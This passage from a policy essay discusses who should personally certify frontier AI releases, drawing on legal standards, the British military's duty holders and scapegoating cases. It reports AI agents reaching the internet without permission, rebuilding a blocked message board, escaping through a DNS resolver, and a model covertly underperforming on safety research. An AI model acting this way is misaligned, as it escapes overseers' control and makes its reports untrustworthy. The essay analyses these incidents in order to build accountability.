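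A care certificate goes further, because the officer states that the developer took reasonable care to prevent severe harm. This is also a matter of negligence, but a court would have to assess the developer's conduct as a whole and then decide whether the officer had good reason to vouch for it. The final version of SB 1047 contained a duty of reasonable care. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes that provision as either creating a new legal duty or spelling out an existing one. If the duty already exists, the certificate mainly makes the officer answerable for it as well.

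American courts sometimes judge care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Skipping a precaution is careless if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose an extra test costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. PL is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless. If the test would lower the chance by only 1 in 100,000, PL is $500,000 and skipping it is reasonable. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a new model, so a court can use the formula to identify what it needs to estimate, but the formula doesn't settle whether skipping the test was careless.

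The most demanding of the four is a risk certificate, in which the officer states that the remaining risk is acceptable. This statement is an opinion, so a law that punished only knowing falsehood would not reach an officer who sincerely held it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court similarly held that a sincere opinion in a share offering is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

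Liability without fault would turn the risk certificate into a guarantee. A court would only have to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the certificate covered it. This would make the court's job simple, but it would be very hard on the officer, who could be held liable for a disaster that no amount of care would have prevented.

The law seldom imposes large penalties on individuals for disasters they could not have foreseen. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, without proof that he intended any offence. But his fine was only $250, and the Court accepted that an executive powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. A large penalty for an unforeseeable AI disaster would be much harsher.

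### Four hard cases

The table assumes that an officer signs on the day of release, and pairs each certificate with the standard of fault in brackets.

| What goes wrong | Disclosure certificate (knowing falsehood) | Framework certificate (negligent checking) | Care certificate (negligence) | Risk certificate (no fault needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability that no test looked for causes harm | Not liable if the account was accurate about what the tests covered | Not liable unless the framework called for such a test | Liable if a careful developer would have looked | Liable |
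| Staff knew a test was weak and nobody disclosed it | Liable only if the officer knew | Liable if the test fell short of the framework and a proper check would have shown it | Liable if the officer should have found out and the developer was careless to rely on the test | Liable if harm follows |
| A change after release makes the model dangerous | Not liable, because the account was true when signed | Not liable for a later breach | Liable if the change was foreseeable and the developer ignored it | Liable, unless the certificate covers only the original version |
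| A model still in internal use causes harm | No certificate exists | No certificate exists | No certificate exists | No certificate exists |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into office software, and after release the model proves very good at disabling water treatment plants. An officer who signed an accurate disclosure certificate would not be liable. The certificate might still have helped, because an outside engineer who read the list of tests could have noticed that none covered water treatment plants before anyone used the model to attack one.

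A care certificate would make the officer liable for the gap only if a careful developer would have thought of it, and that standard rises as developers learn from one another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Since that account is public, a developer that released a similar model without looking for the same failures would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

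The case of the weak test shows that holding officers liable only for statements they know are false can achieve little in a large company. Two testers may know that the model could too easily fail a biology test on purpose, and say so in a chat that the officer never reads. The published score is then misleading, but the officer who certified it has not lied.

Something similar happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server, and the company resumed its cybersecurity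 tests. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet.

A duty to investigate, like the one in section 11, would push the officer to ask about weaknesses. The developer could also have the head of each testing team sign a list of known weaknesses before the officer signs. Many finance departments use similar sign-offs so that executives can certify the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. Liability without fault encourages candour less, because an officer who finds and publishes a weakness is just as liable for any harm as one who never asked.

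Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A developer could therefore make a certified model more capable after release without changing its weights. A sensible certificate would state the version, the tools the model can use and the most thinking time it may have, and would lapse if the developer went beyond these limits. The officer would then have to sign again, which would be workable for a few large changes a year but not for weekly updates.

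### Harm before release

A release certificate does not cover models used only internally, and several of OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 involved such models. The internal-only research model that caused most of the damage in the July incident was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part by reproducing an exploit and copying some private test data into a public dataset. Even a release certificate for Sol would have had little bearing on this incident, because the agents were working with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public systems have.

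*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent got out again on 20 September, while OpenAI was still training and testing the model. The agent's task was to search for information in an offline copy of the web. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models.

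Kahn adds that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. A law that required a signature only at release would have left nobody answerable for those tests, whichever of the four certificates it used.

Moving the signature to the start of internal use would help, but it would sometimes still come too late. Agents in OpenAI's training runs first reached the internet on 26 May, while the models were still in training and before staff had begun using them for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Training lasts weeks, and the model can do things on the last day that it could not do on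 the first, so a single signature at the start of training would soon be out of date.

A care certificate signed before the July cybersecurity tests would at least have given a court something definite to examine. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI thinks one of the causes was that the agents had no safe way to give up. A court could ask whether a careful officer would have let agents work for days on apparently impossible tasks, with reduced safeguards and a shared server with internet access. It would have to allow for hindsight, since the answer looks much more obvious now than it did in June.

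The September incident also shows that a more formal argument for safety can be useful even when one of its assumptions is false. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about the internet was wrong, so anyone who had certified the safety case would have signed a false statement in good faith. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it was clear once an agent reached the internet that the argument for continuing no longer held.

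### A standard the developer can rewrite

A framework certificate is easy to check, but the developer decides how strict the framework is. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before release and the testers are running late. The developer could make the testing optional, and the next day its officer could truthfully certify that the company had followed the framework. California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish and explain any material change to their framework within 30 days. That disclosure might embarrass the company, but it would not make the certificate false.

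Frameworks also differ in strictness. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) compared the versions in force at the time. Meta's required safeguards only if a model had every capability needed to carry out a threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs of danger. One officer could therefore hold a model back while another released a model just like it, and both could truthfully certify that they had complied with their own company's framework.

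A framework can also contain little about a particular risk. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but in May 2026 it was still at an early stage of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. Its rules on manipulation were unfinished, so an officer could hardly breach them.

The certificate would still help catch obvious lapses. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised to publish such information. An officer who had to certify that the company had kept its promises would at least have had to check whether the card had been published.

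The usual remedy is for government to set minimum standards that the developer cannot lower. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough, two questions that a framework certificate combines. Approved private examiners could eventually help check whether the developer follows its framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework is good enough. Regulators would update the standards regularly but could never reduce the margin of safety. The rules would cover internal use, and each developer would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing the framework.

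That arrangement would be much fairer to a certifier. The officer would answer for whether the company had done what it said, and a public body would answer for whether that was enough. Medicines law divides responsibility in roughly this way. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, so at present no officer could certify that a model meets them.

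Regulators could borrow a method from banking to write such standards before they understand the technology as well as companies do. Ayobami describes how American banks used to invent the economic crises they tested their own finances against. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve wrote the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate how they would fare. An AI regulator could similarly specify the attacks and accidents that every developer must test for, and let each developer build the tests. This would stop developers from choosing only easy scenarios, but they could still build weak tests for the hard ones.

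Minimum standards would inevitably lag behind new capabilities. ARI would therefore let senior officials halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court within that time. Ordinarily, though, a model will meet every standard and still pose some risk, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead.

### The British military's duty holders

In the UK's armed forces, named individuals make that kind of decision. The arrangement grew out of a crash on 2 September 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe.

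The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that lists the ways a system could cause serious harm, explains why the precautions against each one are enough, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind that explanation. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (October 2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made the scale of this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ's staff had supported the result without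 reading BAE's reports. The structured argument and the independent endorsement therefore gave little assurance that the Nimrod was safe.

In April 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. Under the new rules, named commanders became duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life from the flying they oversee. The chain usually runs from a station commander through a more senior commander to the head of the service. A duty holder signs for the judgement that each of those risks is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable".

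"Reasonably practicable" has had a fairly exact legal meaning since a 1949 case about a coal mine. A precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For example, suppose a fire detector for a fleet of aircraft would cost £3 million and save one life on average. British government economists value saving a life at roughly £2 million, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the detector, but a duty holder would probably have to fit it. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also suggests ceilings on risk, with an annual risk of death normally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

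This is a better test than the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk, which a very useful model could pass even if the developer had left out a cheap safeguard. A duty holder has to adopt the safeguard first, however useful the aircraft is. This test is also easier for a court to apply, because the argument is often about why nobody took a particular precaution. A court could ask why an AI developer declined a month of outside testing, though it would still need a rough idea of how much risk the testing would have removed.

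Duty holders have the authority their responsibility requires, including the power to stop the flying. If they cannot make a risk tolerable with the money, people and equipment they have, they must refer it up the chain, ultimately to a service chief with far more say over spending. They also have help judging the aircraft's design. Engineers supply the technical evidence, and a separate authority issues the "release to service", which sets the limits within which crews may fly that type.

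Prosecutors cannot charge the ministry under the Health and Safety at Work Act because it is part of the Crown, but they can charge the individuals who work for it. By contrast, fines in AI usually fall on the developer rather than on the people who approved the model.

There is little evidence on how well the system works beyond some individual cases. Fatal accidents are too rare for a year or two of figures to prove much, and the ministry introduced duty holders along with a new regulator and new accident investigators, so their effects are hard to separate. In one case, the RAF was willing to stop an activity before anyone died. In April 2014 it grounded all of the air cadets' gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy, and most cadets went without gliding for years.

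A less encouraging case is the collision of two Tornado jets off the Scottish coast in July 2012, which killed three airmen. The ministry had been considering a collision warning system for years, and the official inquiry counted the lack of one among the contributory factors. A duty holder can know about a risk and still have to wait for someone else to fund the fix.

The ministry later extended duty holding beyond aviation. In 2021 an internal review found that the Army had not acted on earlier safety warnings about Ajax, an armoured vehicle whose noise and vibration had put soldiers at risk during trials. Making a commander accountable evidently does not ensure that warnings reach someone who will act on them.

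OpenAI has a partly similar arrangement for training. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the company's September guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the training team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. A senior leader in charge of the training is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident.

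The dissent report is a good answer to the Nimrod problem, since somebody has to read the safety case to attack it. The veto resembles a duty holder's power to stop flying. But safety cases are newer in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out what such a case could argue: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not use its dangerous abilities. It also warns that researchers had yet to establish best practice for making these arguments. The British system is also backed by a regulator and criminal law, whereas 卜 reports that OpenAI holds its leaders to account through their performance reviews.

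## When the signature puts blame on the wrong person

After a disaster, prosecutors and journalists can start with the name on the signed certificate. That person may be at fault, but may also be an employee who could have done little to prevent the harm and whose punishment would be convenient for everyone above them.

A scapegoat is someone who is punished for an outcome they lacked the knowledge, authority or resources to prevent, while the people who had those things go unpunished. Knowledge has to include whatever the person would have learned by asking sensible questions, or anyone could avoid blame by not asking. This definition is stricter than common usage, which covers anyone who takes the blame while others escape, and real cases can be tested against it.

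Suppose the head of testing at a developer warns that its biology tests are too weak and asks for six more weeks. Her certificate mentions the weakness, the chief executive launches anyway, and the model later helps someone make a toxin. Fining her alone would make her a scapegoat, because she knew about the problem but had no authority to delay the launch. If she could have delayed it and never asked how the tests worked, a fine would be fair. If she and the chief executive both could have delayed it and both ignored a warning, a regulator that fined only her would enforce the law unequally. She would still deserve the fine, and the remedy would be to fine him too.

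Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them kept raising the nose until the plane stalled. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover could only count as the pilots' failure.

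A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. It can also form without anyone being punished, as it did with the Air France pilots, who died. Elish writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability, but the two can overlap. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who should have been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control over the car, so she was not a pure scapegoat, but she had much less than the people who designed the system.

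A release law could accidentally have the same effect. If it treated a model as properly released whenever a human had signed, every later failure would look like the signer's fault.

### Accepting the blame in advance

One possible answer is that people who agreed to take the blame cannot complain about getting it. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) made a proposal of this kind for hypothetical military robots that choose their own goals. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly answer for such a robot's war crimes. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and punishing a person who did not control it would be unfair.

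Champagne and Tonkens reply that someone of high rank could sign a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever the robots did in return for the prestige of the office. They compare this with a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's misconduct even without having caused it. They accept that their proposal, like scapegoating, assigns blame without a causal link, but think that informed consent removes the arbitrariness. They add that if no commander would sign, the military should not deploy the robots.

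That last point applies well to AI. If no well-informed executive at a developer were willing to sign for a model, the public would have good reason to worry about it.

But a commander who consents by signing gains no more control over what the robot does later. Sparrow had already objected that officers would sometimes be responsible for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

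Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, turns this into a dilemma in which the blank check is either unfair or unnecessary. It is unfair if the commander was not at fault, because blame requires fault. A lorry driver who takes every care and still hits a child has done nothing wrong, and signing a form beforehand would not make the driver blameworthy. If the commander was at fault, the blank check is unnecessary because she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything.

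Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict liability, which does not require fault. Kiener answers that strict criminal liability normally covers minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike war crimes. The commander would also have a real choice only once, when she took the job. Letting her choose again before each mission would be fairer, but then she might decline, and nobody would be responsible for the robots.

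A release certifier would not face this second difficulty. The certifier decides on each release separately, and if the law blocks any release without a certificate, a refusal means there is no released model to answer for. The objection about fault still applies, because someone who did everything a careful person would do is not to blame for a failure nobody could have found, even if they signed the certificate.

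Kiener would let people take on a lighter burden called answerability, a duty to explain what happened and, where appropriate, apologise and help prevent a repetition. A certifier could fairly accept this duty for every release, including those that go wrong through nobody's fault. Fines and professional bans would then apply only to certifiers who had been careless or dishonest.

### Boeing and L'Aquila

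Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot.

Forkner worked with simulators and advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on what pilots needed to learn, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. He was neither an engineer nor a test pilot. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from the FAA that Boeing's engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds. After a surprise in the simulator in November 2016, he had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

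Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. They argued that the simulator had malfunctioned and that he did not learn of the change until after the first crash. A senior engineer testified to having confirmed the change to Forkner by phone, but the defence pointed out that there was no record of the call and that Boeing's engineering department had kept sending Forkner's group a document that left the change out. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to find him not guilty on all four counts of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison.

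Forkner deserved some blame. He had pressed Lion Air, the airline in the first crash, to drop a request for full simulator training. If prosecutors had proved that he lied to the FAA, it would have been fair to punish him for the lie. But he had no authority over the design of MCAS, which was the main cause of the crashes.

Forkner's superiors fared better with prosecutors. In January 2021 the Justice Department reached a settlement with Boeing that explicitly cleared its senior management. The department later accused the company of breaching the agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 after a new settlement. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. According to the SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, he paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety after the crashes. He did not admit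 or deny the findings, which concerned his public statements, not the aircraft's design. Forkner's case therefore fits the definition of scapegoating, except that the jury acquitted him.

An Italian court convicted people over a judgement about risk. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city of L'Aquila for months when a government risk commission met there on 31 March 2009. In a television interview shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not regard that as reassuring. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Some of them had stayed indoors that night, although local families traditionally slept outside after a strong tremor.

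In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had assessed the risk superficially and falsely reassured the public, but newspapers around the world reported that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

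The scientists knew that a large earthquake was possible and that nobody could say when. They could have explained this to residents more clearly, but they could not order an evacuation or strengthen a building. De Bernardinis did control what he said on television, so his conviction is much closer to fair accountability. His superior, Guido Bertolaso, had arranged the meeting and called it a media operation in a recorded phone call. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

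An AI certifier who honestly judged a risk to be acceptable would be in much the same position as the six scientists. The appeal court eventually judged them by the scientific knowledge available at the time, but they had spent two years facing prison.

### Two security chiefs

Joe Sullivan's case is different because his offence was a cover-up. In 2016, when he was Uber's chief security officer, hackers stole personal details of 57 million customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had recently testified to it under oath. Uber paid the hackers $100,000. According to Courthouse News Service's *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025), Sullivan treated the payment as a "bug bounty", a reward for researchers who report security flaws, and had the hackers sign non-disclosure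 agreements.

A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and concealing a serious crime. He was sentenced to three years' probation in 2023, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). In June 2026 he was still asking the Supreme Court to review it, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

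Sullivan knew about the breach and ran the response to it, so he was not a scapegoat. But Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, also knew about it, and prosecutors never charged him. The judge asked why at sentencing. This was unequal enforcement, and a certificate signed by Sullivan alone would have made it worse by giving prosecutors even less reason to pursue anyone above him.

Tim Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, is a harder case. Hackers had broken into the company's Orion software, which thousands of organisations used. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, but no other executive, over statements about the company's security. It relied partly on internal presentations in which Brown had warned his superiors that critical assets were very vulnerable. He had not drafted the main public statement at issue, according to Morrison Foerster's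 *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, although the SEC alleged that he had helped spread it.

A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let the fraud claims over that statement continue. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion, so it neither cleared Brown nor showed that the case against him was sound. He received no penalty but spent two years as a defendant.

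The SEC also alleged that Brown had signed internal statements about security controls, and that senior executives relied on those statements when they approved the company's filings. Sign-offs like these help information reach senior executives, but they also give those executives someone lower down to blame.

### TSB's attestation

The closest match to a release certificate is a document that Carlos Abarca signed in April 2018 as chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was about to move its customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell, had built the platform. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish business before he joined TSB.

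On 5 April SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the letter consisted partly of good intentions and expectations. Some tests were unfinished, and one of four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed it was ready. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up the fallback of copying the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations contained caveats.

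On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. It summarised SABIS's assurance in one paragraph and added: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked SABIS for an updated letter or checked whether it had questioned its suppliers' claims. SABIS's letter was not in the board's papers. TSB switched systems that weekend, and customers immediately had trouble using their accounts. The problems affected 1.9 million people and were not fully resolved until December.

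The regulator fined Abarca £116,600, 15% of his annual income, for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. It reduced the fine to £81,620 because he settled early. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness.

Abarca had knowledge, authority and resources. He knew that tests were outstanding when SABIS wrote to him, and that problems had occurred with services already moved to the platform. He had been instrumental in postponing the switch the previous autumn, so he could plausibly have argued for another delay. Asking for a fresh letter would have taken almost no effort. The penalty was modest and looks like fair accountability.

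The treatment of his superiors is more debatable. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left in September 2018 after MPs on the Treasury committee lost confidence in him. The chairman insisted that Pester was "not the fall guy", according to City A.M.'s *Paul Pester steps down as TSB CEO after IT outages*. The Week's *TSB IT crisis* reports that Pester forfeited a £2 million bonus but left with £1.7 million. That payment is about 20 times Abarca's fine. Regulators did not fine Pester personally. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines, according to the Bank of England.

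A release certificate could easily have the same weakness as Abarca's attestation. If a certifier writes that the testing team expects the last results to be satisfactory, the board may think they already are. The certificate should separate actual results from expected ones, and the board should receive the evidence behind it.

### The engineer who would not sign

Allan McDonald declined to sign a kind of certificate for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. He directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, and was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 27 January 1986, the night before the scheduled launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C),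 the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

NASA's managers objected strongly. Thiokol's executives asked for a break in the conference call, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice, and NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. McDonald, as Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would normally have signed it, but he refused. His superior in Utah, Joe Kilminster, signed and faxed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

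McDonald knew about the danger and used what authority he had. His refusal to sign protected his conscience and, later, his reputation, but it did not delay the launch, because someone else could sign. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' initial advice. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission what had happened, then put him in charge of redesigning the joints after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

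A release certifier's refusal must do more than McDonald's refusal did. It must bind the company, so that no superior can sign instead. The certifier must record the reasons at the time, when nobody knows how the release would have turned out. The record must also reach someone outside the company, such as the regulator, within a day or two.

Medicines law provides only part of this, because a plant manager can still look for another Qualified Person who will sign. An AI law could prevent this by barring any second certificate for the same model on the same evidence until the regulator had seen the refusal. If the developer fixed the problem, the original certifier could reconsider. If the developer thought the certifier was wrong, it could appeal to the regulator, and an official who allowed the release would have to sign for that decision. The appeal matters because a certifier can be mistaken,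 and one employee should not be able to block a useful model for ever.

### When an AI system runs the tests

AI systems now carry out much of the testing that a certifier would rely on. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research. A certifier who received a clean report from such a model might have no obvious reason to doubt it.

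Abarca's case suggests how far the certifier's responsibility should go. The regulator expected him to question the supplier's assurances, but not to test the bank's platform himself. A certifier could similarly ask staff to plant 40 known flaws in a system and see how many the AI tester finds. The certifier would have some reason to trust the tester's other results if it found 38, but signing without further tests would be careless if it found only 15. Staff could also repeat a sample of the tests by hand or with a model from another developer.

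None of these checks is conclusive, since a capable model might recognise the planted flaws and work harder on them. But a certifier who ran the checks and still received misleading results would not have known enough to prevent the harm. Punishing that person while sparing executives who had replaced human testers to save money would be scapegoating. It would also create a crumple zone, because the company could keep presenting its AI tester as reliable and blame the failure on the human.

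### Protecting the person who signs

A binding refusal does not help if the company appoints someone who will never refuse. The law can make such an appointment less attractive by requiring the chief executive to sign as well. A chief executive usually has the authority to delay a release and the money to pay for more tests, so after a careless release the company could not blame a middle manager instead. The chief executive will probably understand the tests less well than the head of testing, so both should sign and either should be able to refuse. The Senior Managers Regime's test of reasonable steps would suit the chief executive well.

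The law should also state that a certificate does not transfer anyone else's liability to the signer. The developer would still pay for the harm, and a tester who hid a bad result or a director who cut the testing budget would still be liable. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that harm from AI leaves many people responsible rather than no one. If that is right, investigators should start with the certificate and never stop because someone signed it.

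A company can still retaliate after a refusal, as Thiokol did. California's 2025 act protects some safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks, but it might not cover a certifier who withheld a signature and reported nothing. A certification law could require an outside review whenever a company dismisses or demotes a certifier within perhaps two years of a refusal. The company would have to prove that it had a separate reason. A review is better than a ban because some dismissals would be justified, since a certifier who refuses may also be bad at the job.

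Hindsight is harder to exclude. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% considered the city negligent, although both groups had the same evidence about the risk of a flood. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

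A judge's instruction to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to protect a certifier. It would probably work better to keep a sealed copy of everything the certifier had on the day of signing, and give it to independent experts who are not told what happened next. They could review it alongside files from releases that caused no harm, and say which certifiers had been careless. The experts will often guess which file led to the disaster, because a disastrous AI release would be famous. The sealed file would still stop a prosecutor from relying on a warning sent only after the launch.

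## Whether the certifier can be insured or indemnified

Suppose a court orders a release certifier to pay $20 million to victims of a cyberattack carried out with the help of her company's model. She is unlikely to pay much of it herself, because her employer may pay first and an insurer next, leaving her only the remainder. Lawmakers who want the penalty to be personal need to know how much of it she would pay.

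### The company pays first

Indemnification is a company's promise to pay the legal costs and liabilities of its staff. Its limits depend on where the company is incorporated. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and so is Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public.

Section 145 of Delaware's company law, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (Delaware Code, 2023), allows a company to pay an employee's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines when outsiders sue or the state prosecutes. The employee must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company's interests or at least did not harm them. In a criminal case, the employee must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A conviction does not automatically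 rule out payment.

A careless certifier would often pass this test, because she might overlook a warning in a long report and still honestly believe that the launch was good for the company. A certifier who knowingly signed a false statement would usually fail it. Unless a new law forbade it, a Delaware developer could therefore reimburse certifiers for many negligence penalties, including penalties for carelessly signing a care certificate.

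The rules are stricter when the company sues its employee, or when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The company may pay for the defence, but Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company has no power to pay the judgment. If the employee loses, the company needs a court's permission even to pay the legal fees.

Directors who are not parties to the case usually decide whether to indemnify a current director or officer, though independent lawyers or the shareholders can also decide. Some of those directors may have pressed for the launch. The company may advance legal fees during the case if the person promises to repay them should they not qualify for indemnification. It must reimburse only directors and certain senior officers who win. A head of testing would probably need a contract that provided more protection.

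Lawmakers can prohibit indemnification. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let DHB Industries, a maker of body armour, indemnify two former executives for pay they might have to return under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act does not mention indemnification, so the court had to infer the ban. An AI law should state the ban explicitly.

### When the company cannot pay

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims made against company leaders personally. A typical policy has three parts. Side A pays the leaders directly when the company cannot indemnify them, Side B repays the company when it indemnifies them, and Side C covers the company itself, mainly against shareholders' claims.

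Side A coverage would matter most after a disaster, because the developer might be bankrupt and the certifier could not then count on it for help. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a 2025 Delaware case against the board of a pharmaceutical company that had gone bankrupt after years of safety violations. The board had no process for bringing the regulator's warning letters to its directors, and the judge let the claim proceed.

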